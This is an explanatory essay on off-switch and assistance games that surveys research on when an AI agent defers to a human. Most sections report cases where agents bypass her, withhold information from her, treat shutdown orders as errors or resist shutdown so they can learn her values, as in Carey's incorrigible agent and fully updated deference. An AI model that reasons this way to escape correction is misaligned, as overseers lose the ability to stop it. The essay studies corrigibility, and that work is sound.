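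The human's time also matters. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. They also cite an internal Anthropic study that describes employees building tools to sort through competing requests from their agents. Treating questions as free may even be self-defeating if too many questions make someone answer carelessly. An agent that is 99% sure stops asking once it expects her to err more than 1% of the time, whatever the communication cost. Frequent questions can also hide warnings. In Tong's warehouse example, a human who hears a question before every grasp can't tell which one is a warning. Tong suggests making questions scarce so that they carry information. A communication cost is one way to do that, although an agent that shares her payoff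 already has a reason to avoid false alarms if she will respond by stopping a safe grasp.

The case for asking despite the cost is stronger if the agent may be overconfident. Suppose an assistant claims to be 99% sure but is right only 90% of the time. Over 1,000 changes, its user gets a total value of 850 if it always asks and 800 if it acts directly, so asking gains her 0.05 per change. If the assistant were right 99% of the time, asking would instead lose her 0.04 per change.

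That trade looks best for actions that could do serious harm. Suppose an agent estimates a 1 in 2,000 chance of an outcome worth −50. By that estimate, her answer is worth 0.025, so the agent won't ask if answering costs her 0.05. If the estimate is right, asking anyway would leave her 0.025 worse off. If the true chance is ten times higher, her answer is worth 0.25, five times its cost.

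## Can more communication make the agent defer less?

Both cost and the size of the channel can limit what the two players tell each other. A dialogue box with the buttons "Allow" and "Stop" takes almost no effort to use, but it doesn't let the agent explain what it has noticed or the human explain her answer. This hardly matters in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' original game, because the human already knows what the action is worth to her.

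Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their version, chance picks a state of the world and each player observes only part of it. The moves are the same, the players still share one payoff, and asking is free. The human is still rational, but she may not know U, so she allows an action when its expected utility, given what she knows, is positive.

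Under these conditions, an agent whose only goal is to satisfy a human's preferences sometimes does better by not consulting her, even though she is rational and consulting her is free.

### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues' main example is about a human who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent writes a program to do the job. The program is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the agent knows which. It can run the code at once, ask her whether to run it, or drop it. If the code doesn't run, the payoff is 0. If it does, the payoff is:

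| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, but legacy code only fails on the newer one. The +5 payoff is higher than the +3 payoff because version 2.0 runs faster.

Suppose the agent always asks. The human doesn't know which kind of code the agent has written, so she averages over both kinds. On version 1.0 the average is (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and she refuses. On version 2.0 it is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, and she agrees. The code therefore runs only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

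The agent can do better by running legacy code immediately and asking only about modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. Legacy code therefore runs on both versions, while modern code runs only on version 2.0, where it works. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

No other plan beats this one. Running the code only in the two good cases would give a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, but the human would have to accept legacy code and refuse modern code on version 1.0, and do the reverse on version 2.0, without knowing which kind she had. Any plan she can follow therefore runs something harmful or blocks something useful. The smallest loss comes from running legacy code on version 2.0, which loses 1 in one case out of four.

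If the agent asks her about legacy code, she gives the wrong answer whichever version she has. With version 1.0, she refuses code that would have been worth 3 to her, and with version 2.0, she allows code that is worth −1. For the agent, deferring is worth −0.5 on average and acting directly is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. For modern code, deferring is worth 2.5 and both alternatives are worth 0, so Δ is 2.5.

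Her answers about legacy code have a negative covariance with U, in terms of the original game's covariance formula. In that game, a negative covariance required a human who tended to choose badly, but here she makes the best choice she can without seeing the code.

### What the human can infer from a question

If the human knows the agent's plan, she learns something when it asks. Under the plan worth 7/4, a question means that the code is modern. The agent's choice between asking and acting works as a one-bit message, even though the agent hasn't described the code. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication.

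The meaning of the agent's question depends on the plan. Suppose the agent instead ran modern code at once and asked only about legacy code. The human should then agree on version 1.0 and refuse on version 2.0, the opposite of her earlier answers to the same question. This plan is worth only (3 − 5 + 5)/4 = 3/4, because modern code would sometimes crash the older system. The players also need to agree on which plan they are following. If the agent asks only about modern code while the human believes it asks only about legacy code, she allows the crash and blocks the useful run, and the expected payoff falls to (3 − 1 − 5)/4 = −3/4.

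The best plan in this game still works under a milder misunderstanding, in which the human draws no conclusion from the agent's question. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, as she did when the agent always asked. In Tong's warehouse, the same misunderstanding can change the human's answer, because her answer depends on whether she takes the question as a warning.

### One player who knows everything the other knows

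The players don't need such conventions when one of them knows everything relevant that the other knows. If that player is the human, the agent always defers in at least one best joint plan, and if it is the agent, there is at least one in which it never defers.

Garber and colleagues call a player's observation redundant if it adds no information about the state once the other player's observation is known. This condition is weaker than it sounds. If the agent has only a blurred photograph of a letter that the human has read, its observation is redundant, even though she doesn't know which words are blurred. She also doesn't need to know the whole state. She may be unsure whether an action will turn out well, but an agent that knows nothing further can't improve on her decision.

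The original game is a special case in which the human knows U exactly, so the agent's observation is redundant. The result extends Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem to a human who is also uncertain about U, provided the agent has no private information.

A wide enough channel has the same effect. In the version with messages, each player sends one message from a fixed list after making its observation and before anyone acts. The messages don't affect the payoff directly, so game theorists call them cheap talk. If the agent's list has a different message for everything it might observe, the agent can report what it saw and let the human decide. Likewise, a human with a long enough list can report what she saw and leave the decision to the agent.

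In the File Deletion Game, two possible messages are enough to reach the highest payoff. If the agent can send "legacy" or "modern", it can always defer, and the human runs the code exactly when it works. If the human can send "1.0" or "2.0", the agent can run the code exactly when it works without consulting her again. Both channels give a payoff of 2, so a designer who only wants the highest payoff has no reason to prefer the channel that leaves the final decision to the human over the one that lets the agent act without her.

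These results show what the agent can do without loss, but it may also lose nothing by doing the opposite. Once the human has reported version 2.0, an agent with modern code could still ask permission, and she would agree, giving the same payoff. Like the agent that is certain of U, it has no positive reason to ask, because the payoffs are equal.

### A better-informed human may get fewer questions

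Between the extremes, the agent can defer less when the human learns more. Garber and colleagues prove this with a variant of the file example. The operating system is now version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and the agent sees the code's type.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
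| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 1, the code is worth (1 − 5 − 2 + 3)/4 = −0.75 on average, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she agrees. The agent does best by asking about both types, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full version number, the best joint plan is for her to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 1.1 and 2.0, while the agent runs type A without asking and asks about type B. The code runs in every case except the one worth −5, so the payoff is (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

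Her new knowledge raises the value of always asking from 1 to 7/6, but it helps more if the agent stops asking about type A. When she saw only the first digit, asking about type A blocked both the +1 and the −2, which saved 1 on balance. Now that she sees the whole number, she allows the −2, because on version 1.1 she hopes for type B, but she still refuses the +1, because on version 1.0 she fears type B. Asking about type A now only loses the +1, so Δ for that type falls from +1/3 to −1/3.

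Giving the agent less information can also make it ask less. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code, but it may add new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
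| **Novice** | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can count bugs accurately asks when there are few or some, since an expert will refuse, and goes ahead when there are many, since everyone gains. This earns 11/6, the highest achievable payoff. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it has to treat them alike. Asking in both cases would lose the expert's +2, while acting in both does her only 1 of harm. So it acts in both and asks only when there are few bugs. Its payoff drops to 10/6, and it asks in one third of cases instead of two thirds.

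Garber and colleagues explain all of this with one mechanism. Each pair of plans, one for the human and one for the agent, makes the action go ahead in some set of states. What the players can observe determines which sets they can reach, and the best pair of plans reaches the most valuable of these. In the example with three versions, the players would have liked to run the code in every case except the −5 one, but at first they couldn't because the human was unable to tell version 1.0 from 1.1. Her new information made that set reachable, and reaching it required an agent that runs type A without asking. The mechanism has no general tendency towards sets that need more deference or less.

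### Better information still never hurts the payoff

Making either player better informed never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan. Garber and colleagues derive this two-player counterpart of Blackwell's result on garbled information from a theorem in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010). That paper compares ways of distributing information among players who want the same thing.

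Two players can do better with less information in total if one of them has the fact that matters. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, each 1 or 2, and the action is worth +2 if they differ and −1 if they match. If the human sees one number and the agent sees the other, the best they can do is 3/4 on average. If instead the human learns only whether the numbers differ and the agent sees nothing, they average 1, even though the human's fact could be worked out from the two numbers. The theorem therefore treats players as less informed only if their observations could be produced by adding noise to each player's original observation separately, possibly guided by a shared coin toss, and not by merging the two observations.

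Giving the players more messages to choose from can't lower their best payoff, because they can ignore the additional ones and follow their old plan, just as Good's gambler could ignore new evidence.

### One extra message

A longer list can't reduce the payoff, but it can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent has three possible observations. Two are rare, each with a small probability p, and the third is common, with probability 1 − 2p. The human is in one of four equally likely situations.

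| The human's situation | Rare case 1 | Rare case 2 | Common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| **2** | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| **3** | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| **4** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Each entry is a payoff multiplied by the probability of its column. If p is 0.01, the 5 in the first column stands for a payoff of 500, so the rare cases have very high stakes. A plan's expected payoff is the sum of the entries where the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

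Suppose first that the agent can ask but can't say anything else. If it always asks, the human has to judge each row as a whole. The first three rows have negative totals and the last adds up to 30, so she agrees only in situation 4, and the payoff is 30/4. If the agent instead acts directly in the common case, which contributes −1 − 1 + 1 + 10 = 9, and asks only in the rare ones, which contribute 20, the payoff is 29/4. Always deferring is therefore best.

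If the agent has two messages, it can tell the human which of the rare cases it has observed. She then agrees in situations 1 and 4 for rare case 1, and in situations 2 and 4 for rare case 2, which is worth 15 each time. The agent acts directly in the common case, which adds 9, and the payoff rises to 39/4. The agent now defers with probability 2p, which is 2% if p is 0.01. No entry in the table depends on p, so p can be arbitrarily small without changing these payoffs.

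With a third message, the agent can also report the common case. The human then blocks both −1 entries, the payoff is 41/4, and the agent again always defers.

However, Garber and colleagues overlook a plan in their proof. An agent with two messages could still always defer, sending the same message for rare case 2 and the common case. On hearing that message, the human would agree in situations 2 and 4, for a total of 24. Adding the 15 from rare case 1 also gives 39, so the plans tie and the agent doesn't have to defer less. Changing the 1 in the common case to 1.5 fixes the proof. Acting directly there then brings the total to 39.5, while always deferring brings at most 39. Without messages, always deferring is still better, at 30 to 29.5.

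The agent in this example leaves out information because it has too few messages to convey everything it knows, not because it is hiding anything. It uses the messages for the emergencies, so the human's answers fit the emergencies better and the routine case worse. The agent then stops asking about the routine case.

### Messages from the human

Garber and colleagues also construct a game in which the agent defers less when the human has one fewer message to send, although one might expect it to need her permission less often when she can tell it more. The human is in one of four situations, the agent makes one of five observations, and all twenty combinations are equally likely. The action is worth a positive amount in the eight combinations listed here and −30 in the other twelve.

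| The agent observes | The human is in situation | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1 or 3 | +10 |
| **A** | 1 or 2 | +1 |
| **B** | 1 | +1 |
| **C** | 3 or 4 | +1 |
| **D** | 3 | +1 |

Without messages, the players concentrate on observation X, where the large gains are. When the agent observes X, it asks the human, who agrees in situations 1 and 3 and refuses in situations 2 and 4. Asking after any other observation would then risk a loss of 30 for a gain of 1, so the agent switches itself off instead. The payoff is 20/20 = 1.

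Now she can send one of two messages, meaning "situation 1 or 2" and "situation 3 or 4". If the agent gets the first message and has observed A, it knows the action is worth +1, so it acts directly. If it has observed B, the action is good in situation 1 and terrible in situation 2, so it asks. If it has observed C or D, it switches itself off. After the second message, it acts directly if it has observed C, asks if it has observed D, and switches itself off if it has observed A or B. The action can now go ahead in all eight combinations where its value is positive, and the payoff is 26/20 = 1.3.

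| Share of cases in which the agent | No messages | Two messages |
|---|---|---|
| Defers | 20% | 40% |
| Acts directly | 0% | 20% |
| Switches itself off | 80% | 40% |

Taking away the human's message halves how often the agent defers, but it also stops the agent from ever acting directly, the only one of its three choices that disables the off switch. Garber and colleagues measure how often the agent waits for the human, and by that measure losing the message makes things worse. Someone who cares only about whether she could have stopped a harmful action would conclude the opposite. In the earlier examples, with the versions, the bugs and the extra message for the agent, however, the agent defers less because it acts directly more often.

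### A human who reads nothing into the question

All of these plans assume that the human knows how the agent decides when to ask. Real people may not reason about this, so Garber and colleagues also study a human who relies only on her own observations and infers nothing from the agent's decision to ask. The agent knows this and chooses its best response.

In the examples with the three versions and the bugs, a human who doesn't reason about the agent gives the same answers as one who does. The agent therefore still asks her less when she knows more or when it knows less, so implicit communication can't fully explain those results.

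The guarantee about payoffs does change. More information for the agent still never hurts, because the human has become a predictable part of its environment and it faces an ordinary decision problem. But giving the human more information can hurt. For example, suppose a game has three equally likely situations for the human and two equally likely observations, A and B, for the agent. The action is worth +1 in situation 1 whatever the agent sees. In situation 2 it is worth +2 after A and −3 after B. In situation 3 it is worth −4.

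If she can tell all three situations apart, she agrees only in situation 1, because situation 2 averages −0.5. The agent always asks, and the payoff is 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she agrees in both situations 1 and 2, because together they average +0.25. The agent can then protect her by asking after A and switching itself off after B, which earns (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. Knowing more therefore lowers her payoff by 1/6. She would avoid this loss if she understood that the agent asks only after A, since she could then agree in situation 2 and get the 1/2 with full information.

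An agent working for a human like this has a reason to keep information from her. Garber and colleagues compare this to a result about assistance games in which neither player sees everything. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when she plays optimally.

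### How far the examples reach

Each of these results about more or less information shows that a game with the stated property exists, but not how common such games are. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples are natural, meaning that they arise often in the real world, and leave the question open. The one-message example gives some reason for caution, because the switch in the agent's behaviour depends on a particular balance of rare disasters and routine gains. Changing one payoff by half a unit determines whether the agent has to switch.

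The results also describe what happens when both players follow the best joint plan and each can count on the other to do so. Garber and colleagues prove that finding such a plan is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent that learned its behaviour by trial and error might settle on something worse, and it might then defer more or less than the ideal agent.

The File Deletion Game depends less on such coordination. The human answers as she would without any theory of the agent, and an agent that expects those answers can work out from simple averages that it shouldn't ask about legacy code. The payoffs aren't finely balanced either. So private information can give an agent a reason to bypass a rational human even in a game that isn't very contrived, but the claim that extra information or messages make matters worse rests on special constructions.

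The game also ends after one round, so the human never sees the outcome and adjusts, as she does in Tong's repeated game. If the bracket is broken, 90% of grasps end in a dropped item or a toppled stack, which never happens with a sound bracket. She can therefore infer from one accident that there is a hazard, and from then on she would stop the robot if it asked. She doesn't need to understand shelves to infer this, but she can do so only after the damage.

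### A narrow channel and a costly one

A limit on the number of messages works differently from a price on each question. If the price applies only to asking, raising it can never make the agent ask more often under the best joint plan. To see why, let V₁ be the payoff, before costs, of the best plan at a low price c₁, and let q₁ be the probability that the agent asks under that plan. Let V₂ and q₂ be the same quantities for the best plan at a higher price c₂. Each plan is at least as good as the other at its own price, so

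V₁ − c₁q₁ ≥ V₂ − c₁q₂ and V₂ − c₂q₂ ≥ V₁ − c₂q₁.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the Vs and leaves (c₂ − c₁)(q₁ − q₂) ≥ 0, so q₂ can't be larger than q₁. No such rule holds for the number of messages. In the corrected three-case example, the agent always defers with no messages, hardly ever with two, and always with three.

Real channels can be narrow and costly, and the File Deletion Game shows how these limits combine. Suppose each question costs c, with no extra cost for saying which kind of code the agent has written. Always asking is worth 2 − c. Running legacy code at once and asking only about modern code is worth 7/4 − c/2, where the cost is halved because the agent asks half as often. Always asking is better only if c is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 2.5, the agent asks only about modern code, and above 2.5 it doesn't ask at all.

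An agent may therefore run legacy code without permission either because it has no message that describes the code or because asking costs the human too much. In the first case, the agent needs another message, even if its questions are already free. If it can describe the code but each question costs the human 1, only lowering that cost will change its behaviour, not adding more messages.

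## What if the agent's uncertainty is mistaken, runs out or is not worth resolving?

The human and the agent share a payoff in the off-switch game, so an agent that acts without asking expects that to be better for the human too. In the meeting example with a 15% error rate, she gets 0.8 on average if the agent acts and 0.75 if it waits for her answer. Why, then, should she mind losing the switch?

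The person has little reason to mind the agent acting without asking her if its belief about U fits the evidence, its forecast of her answers matches how she really answers, and U includes everything she cares about. But suppose the agent thinks she errs 15% of the time when she really errs 1% of the time. It moves the meeting without asking and she gets 0.8, when asking would have given her 0.89. It also stops collecting the answers that would have shown how reliable she is, so the mistake can last.

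Garber and colleagues raise the same question about their own results, because the best joint plan maximises the human's payoff by definition. They answer that people should understand what makes an agent avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. More importantly, they say, the payoff function may be only the closest available approximation to what the human wants, because most ways of writing payoffs down can't express some of people's more complex preferences.

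In the File Deletion Game, for example, the best plan runs legacy code without asking and has an expected payoff 0.75 higher than always asking. Suppose the human also dislikes having code run on her computer without permission, and the payoff function omits this. The best plan bypasses her half the time. If each bypass reduces her true payoff by more than 1.5, she would be better off with an agent that always asks.

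An incomplete payoff can also make her look unreliable. Suppose she never approves a bad meeting change, but she refuses 15% of the changes that the agent counts as good, because they clash with something it can't represent. All her refusals are sensible, but the agent counts these ones as mistakes. It calculates that her refusals lose 0.135 and prevent 0.1 of harm, so Δ is −0.035 and it stops asking.

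### A reward function with the wrong sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built a small game around a programming error. CIRL is the original name for assistance games. The agent hears the human's orders and decides whether to follow them. It can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. The two cases are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true.

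In 10% of games, the programmers have also made a sign error, and the agent calculates +54 where the true value is −50. A faulty agent calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so no order can change its choice. The 5% of games in which the agent is faulty and the risky action is harmful contribute −2.5 to the average payoff. All the other games together contribute at most 1.45, so the human's average payoff is negative however well she gives orders.

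Carey then adds an off switch. After the agent has started the risky action, the human can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The switch doesn't help, because the faulty agent still thinks carrying on is worth 2 or 54. It also knows that the human occasionally gives an order at random, so it treats the shutdown order as one of those mistakes.

This agent is unsure of the human's preferences, but its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer to her, just as an agent that knows an action is worth either +1 or +3 has no reason to ask before acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem still holds in the sense that deferring to a rational human would do no harm. But the theorem doesn't help her if the agent sees nothing to gain from deferring and thinks she might make a mistake.

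The natural reply is that the designers should have included the possibility of a sign error in the agent's belief. This would work in Carey's example. Suppose the faulty agent gives a 10% probability to having the sign wrong. At the switch, it then thinks that carrying on is worth +2 with probability 0.5, +54 with probability 0.45 and −50 with probability 0.05. If she chooses wrongly with probability ε, the incentive to defer is

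Δ = 2.5(1 − ε) − 25.3ε,

which is positive as long as she errs less than about 9% of the time. But the doubt has to be large enough. If the agent gives only a 0.1% probability to a sign error, it stops deferring once she errs more than about 0.09% of the time.

Carey objects that the designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers will use shortcuts, and each shortcut could introduce a bug. In Milli and colleagues' remedy for a wrong model, the agent obeys at first and checks how well its model accounts for the human's orders, but this check can miss other kinds of error. Carey imagines an agent that can't tell a good action from a bad one and gives both the same label. It sees her choose that label every time, concludes that its model is perfect, and from then on always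 performs the bad action.

Carey also tried an agent whose code forces it to obey every shutdown order. The human can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one is stopped at 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the agent can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where she can give the order, a faulty agent does so and the loss of 50 returns. Giving the agent a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it works properly. If the reward exactly matches what it would have earned by carrying on, small side effects decide what it does. It accepts the switch if the detour is slightly worse for it, and avoids the switch if the detour brings a slight gain, for example because it can reuse the switch's parts.

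Carey chose the 10% chance of a sign error, so the game can't show how likely such failures are. But it illustrates why an agent's uncertainty is a poor substitute for an emergency stop. People need an emergency stop most when the agent's design is faulty, and the fault may be in the part meant to make the agent uncertain. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that still works when the rest of the system is badly specified.

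### An agent that can learn the rest by itself

Carey's faulty agent has too little doubt from the start, but an agent that starts with plenty of doubt could still lose it by learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an agent with a source of information other than the human might disable the switch and use that source instead.

Suppose the assistant can judge from the user's old emails whether a new meeting time suits her, with a 2% error rate. Reading the emails is worth 0.88. Asking is worth 0.9 − ε − c, where c is the cost of asking, so the assistant reads the emails and goes ahead without permission whenever ε + c is above 0.02. Without the emails, it would ask a rational human even if c were 0.05.

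*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, takes this argument much further. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of AI safety research, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In its example, an agent thinks that one of three utility functions is right but doesn't know which, and no outcome is nearly best for all three. The agent begins to act on the first. When it sees its programmers approach the off switch, it concludes that the first is wrong and that the other two are equally likely.

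Suppose the agent is choosing between two equally likely functions and can achieve 10 if it picks the right one and 0 if it picks the wrong one. Guessing is then worth 5, and so is an even compromise between the two. If the agent shuts down, the humans will pursue what they want less efficiently and achieve 7. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing, even though the agent is more capable than the humans. With many more possible functions, a guess would be worth far less, so shutting down could be better even if the humans were far less capable.

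But the agent can also avoid being shut down, study the humans until it knows which function is right, and then act on that function. If the study is certain to succeed, this plan is worth 10. If it succeeds with probability r and otherwise leaves the agent guessing, the plan is worth 10r + 5(1 − r), which is more than 7 when r is above 0.4. The agent can work this out before it has learned anything, so the prospect of learning already gives it a reason to resist shutdown.

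Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the problem using the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While it is unsure of the colour, it has a reason to keep people around and listen to them. Once it asks and they say red, it has no further use for them.

Alexander put the argument to Russell and Yudkowsky and published their replies. Russell answered that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action the agent can propose. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it might do harm, for instance by using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the agent can't be sure people would allow it and so has a reason to let them decide.

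This reply is good when the humans are rational and understand the plan. They would then press the switch only if switching the agent off were better than letting it study them and act on what it learned. Pressing it would be evidence against the whole plan, including the study, so the agent would have no reason to expect 10 from the plan. The reply is weaker if the humans press the switch because they dislike what the agent is doing now, without considering what it might learn. The agent can then accept that its present action is bad and still expect to do better by staying on. This happens in the 100-round game, where the remedy was to let the human say "wait".

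It also fails if the agent's starting belief excludes the truth. The paperclip AI considers many colours but never considers that people might not want paperclips. Nothing people do can teach it that, so it explains their panic in some other way. Russell objected that such an AI is certain of a very bad goal, which could happen only if its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that any rule for learning human values that anyone can state today would leave the AI with values far from the real ones, even after it had seen all the evidence worth collecting. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

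Russell added that a small error would be tolerable, because people who got 99.9% of the utility that a perfect AI would give them would probably still be much better off than on their own. That may well be right, and it is a reason why people might not need the off switch. But an agent with a 0.1% error would still have much the same reason to resist correction as the paperclip AI. Yudkowsky likewise accepted that a rule for learning values is progress towards an AI that nobody would want to stop, but he did not think it helps to build one that people could stop.

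According to Arbital, designers can't keep the agent deferring to humans by making its uncertainty impossible to resolve. The agent defers because it expects human behaviour to depend on the right utility function, and that same dependence lets it learn about the function by watching humans. If designers remove the dependence, the agent can no longer learn, but the humans' decision about the switch also carries no information about the right utility function, so the agent behaves as if it had a fixed goal.

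An agent may remain unsure of a person's goals after watching her, even if nobody designed it to. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies an agent that assumes people act only for themselves and never to teach it anything. Suppose it sees someone pick up a kettle. She would always do this if she wanted only tea, and half the time if she would be happy with tea or coffee. Starting from even odds, the agent can be only two-thirds sure that she wants only tea, however rational she is. If two goals always made the same actions best, the agent could never learn which was hers by watching. She could still tell it, but only if it had a reason to ask and a model in which her answer was evidence about her goal.

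An agent can also become uncertain again after it has learned its user's preferences. An assistant that knows its user's tastes perfectly may not know that she promised this morning to collect a friend from the station. Each new fact like this gives it another reason to ask, so her veto remains useful even after the assistant has learned her general preferences. Arbital's argument, which is explicitly about very capable AI, applies fully only to an agent that can find out such facts without her. For a weaker assistant, the more immediate threat to the veto is that asking her takes more effort than looking elsewhere.

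According to Arbital, a real solution would need an agent that still expects its conclusions about its goal to be wrong after accounting for that expectation. The article compares this to a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Arbital offers the puzzle only as a possible starting point for research.

### Agents that would rather not know

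So far, every agent has valued information and sought it out. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions this too. Good's theorem that free information never hurts doesn't cover every agent, and Neth, a philosopher, names three kinds for which it can fail:

- **Risk-weighted agents** give extra weight to bad outcomes, as many people do.
- **Agents with imprecise probabilities** work with a range, such as "between 70% and 95%", when the evidence doesn't support a single number.
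- **Agents that doubt their own updating** think they might revise their beliefs wrongly after hearing the evidence.

If the human is rational and asking is free, none of these agents has a reason to bypass her, because deferring is at least as good as either alternative whatever the value of U. Any rule that rejects options that are sometimes worse and never better will therefore rank deferring at least as high as the alternatives. The agent doesn't have to update its beliefs, because it only carries out her decision. Neth's argument about information therefore applies only if there is a further complication, such as human error.

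The argument does work when the human can err. A risk-weighted agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting it, which we'll suppose is the square. Moving the meeting without asking gives at least −1, and a further 2 with probability 0.9, so the agent values it at −1 + 0.9² × 2 = 0.62. Now suppose the human errs 15% of the time and the agent may overrule her. If she refuses, the change is still 61% likely to be good, so an ordinary agent would go ahead and lose nothing by listening. The risk-weighted agent would value going ahead at −0.25 and drop the change.

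The agent can foresee this. If it asks, the chance of ending with at least 0 is 0.985 and the chance of +1 is 0.765, so it values asking at −1 + 0.985² + 0.765² = 0.56. That is less than 0.62, so it moves the meeting without asking, even though asking is free and it could ignore the answer. It avoids her answer because a refusal would lead it to do something it now thinks is a mistake. This happens when her error rate is between about 11% and 21%.

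If the agent must obey her answer, as in the off-switch game, the same weighting makes little difference to when it disables the switch. The agent acts directly once she errs more than about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for an ordinary agent. The weighting matters more for actions that are probably bad. If the change is good with probability 0.1, an ordinary agent asks her as long as she errs no more than 10% of the time, while the risk-weighted agent drops the change without asking once she errs more than about 0.6% of the time. In this example, then, caution mostly makes the agent less useful.

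Suppose an agent with imprecise probabilities judges each option by the lowest expected utility in its range. Vagueness about the human's preferences then makes it more inclined to ask her, which protects the off switch, while vagueness about her reliability makes it less inclined to ask. If it knows that the change is good with probability 0.9 but can say only that she errs between 1% and 12% of the time, asking is worth as little as 0.78 and acting is worth 0.8, so it doesn't ask. If instead it knows that she errs 12% of the time but puts the chance that the change is good anywhere from 70% to 95%, acting is worth as little as 0.4 and asking at least 0.58, so it asks.

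An agent could realistically fail to update its beliefs correctly, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. But this matters mainly if the agent hears the human's answer and then decides for itself what to do. If it has to obey her, the remaining danger is that it mishears her, which affects Δ exactly as human error does.

### When the answer may be misleading

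Neth's second argument keeps the ordinary agent and drops the assumption that it learns what the human really wants. The channel may be noisy, she may be lying or deceiving herself, or she may have a strategic reason to mislead it. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks that the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it is worth 40 on average. Asking an honest Alice is worth 40.5, because there is a 10% chance that she dislikes the hotel and the average harm is then 5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, the incentive to defer is

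Δ = 0.5 − 41ε,

so Rob books without asking once ε is above about 1.2%.

The calculation is the same as with a fixed error rate, and a critic could reply that Rob is right not to ask. Neth accepts that not asking looks reasonable if Rob's starting belief is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the correct utility function, because an uncertain agent would defer to the human anyway. Once the human's answers can mislead, whether the agent defers depends on its starting belief, which designers may find just as hard to specify correctly.

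Neth's paper also includes a hotel example from Russell, which shows how a bad starting belief can leave Alice worse off. In that version, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Suppose Rob believes the range is −10 to 90, and 2% of Alice's answers are misleading. Rob expects 40 and books without asking, which gives her 10 on average, while asking would have given her about 17.5. With the correct belief, Rob would have asked as long as fewer than 31% of her answers were misleading.

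Neth worries most about irreversible actions, and borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A confident agent that doesn't quite trust people's answers might carry out the plan without asking. Suppose the plan is worth +1 if people don't mind the sky and −1,000 if they do, and their answers are misleading 2% of the time. The agent then asks unless it thinks the chance that they would mind is below about 1 in 49,000. This is somewhat reassuring, because an agent that skips the question must have either very good evidence that people wouldn't mind or a very bad belief. The example is therefore mostly another case of a wrong starting belief, though the harm here couldn't be undone.

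Designers could try to make the agent ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts this would last, because a machine that couldn't account for people misleading each other would be bad at many tasks, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy. An agent that trusted every answer would also be easy to fool.

Neth concludes that the approach must rely either on strong assumptions about the agent, which may not hold for real machines, or on weak ones, which apply widely but prove little. This is a fair criticism of any claim that uncertainty guarantees deference. It is a weaker objection to the claim that uncertainty helps, because an agent with well-founded doubts still asks about most actions that could go badly wrong.

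### Agents that defer only when alone

Even a well-designed agent with a sensible belief may behave differently when another agent is present. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) models two agents under one human. Each agent can act directly, defer or switch itself off, and all three players receive the same payoff. The paper examines whether two agents that would each defer if the other were off will also defer when both are running.

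They first found an exact limit for a single agent with a normal belief and the noisy human from the 2017 paper. The agent defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2η),

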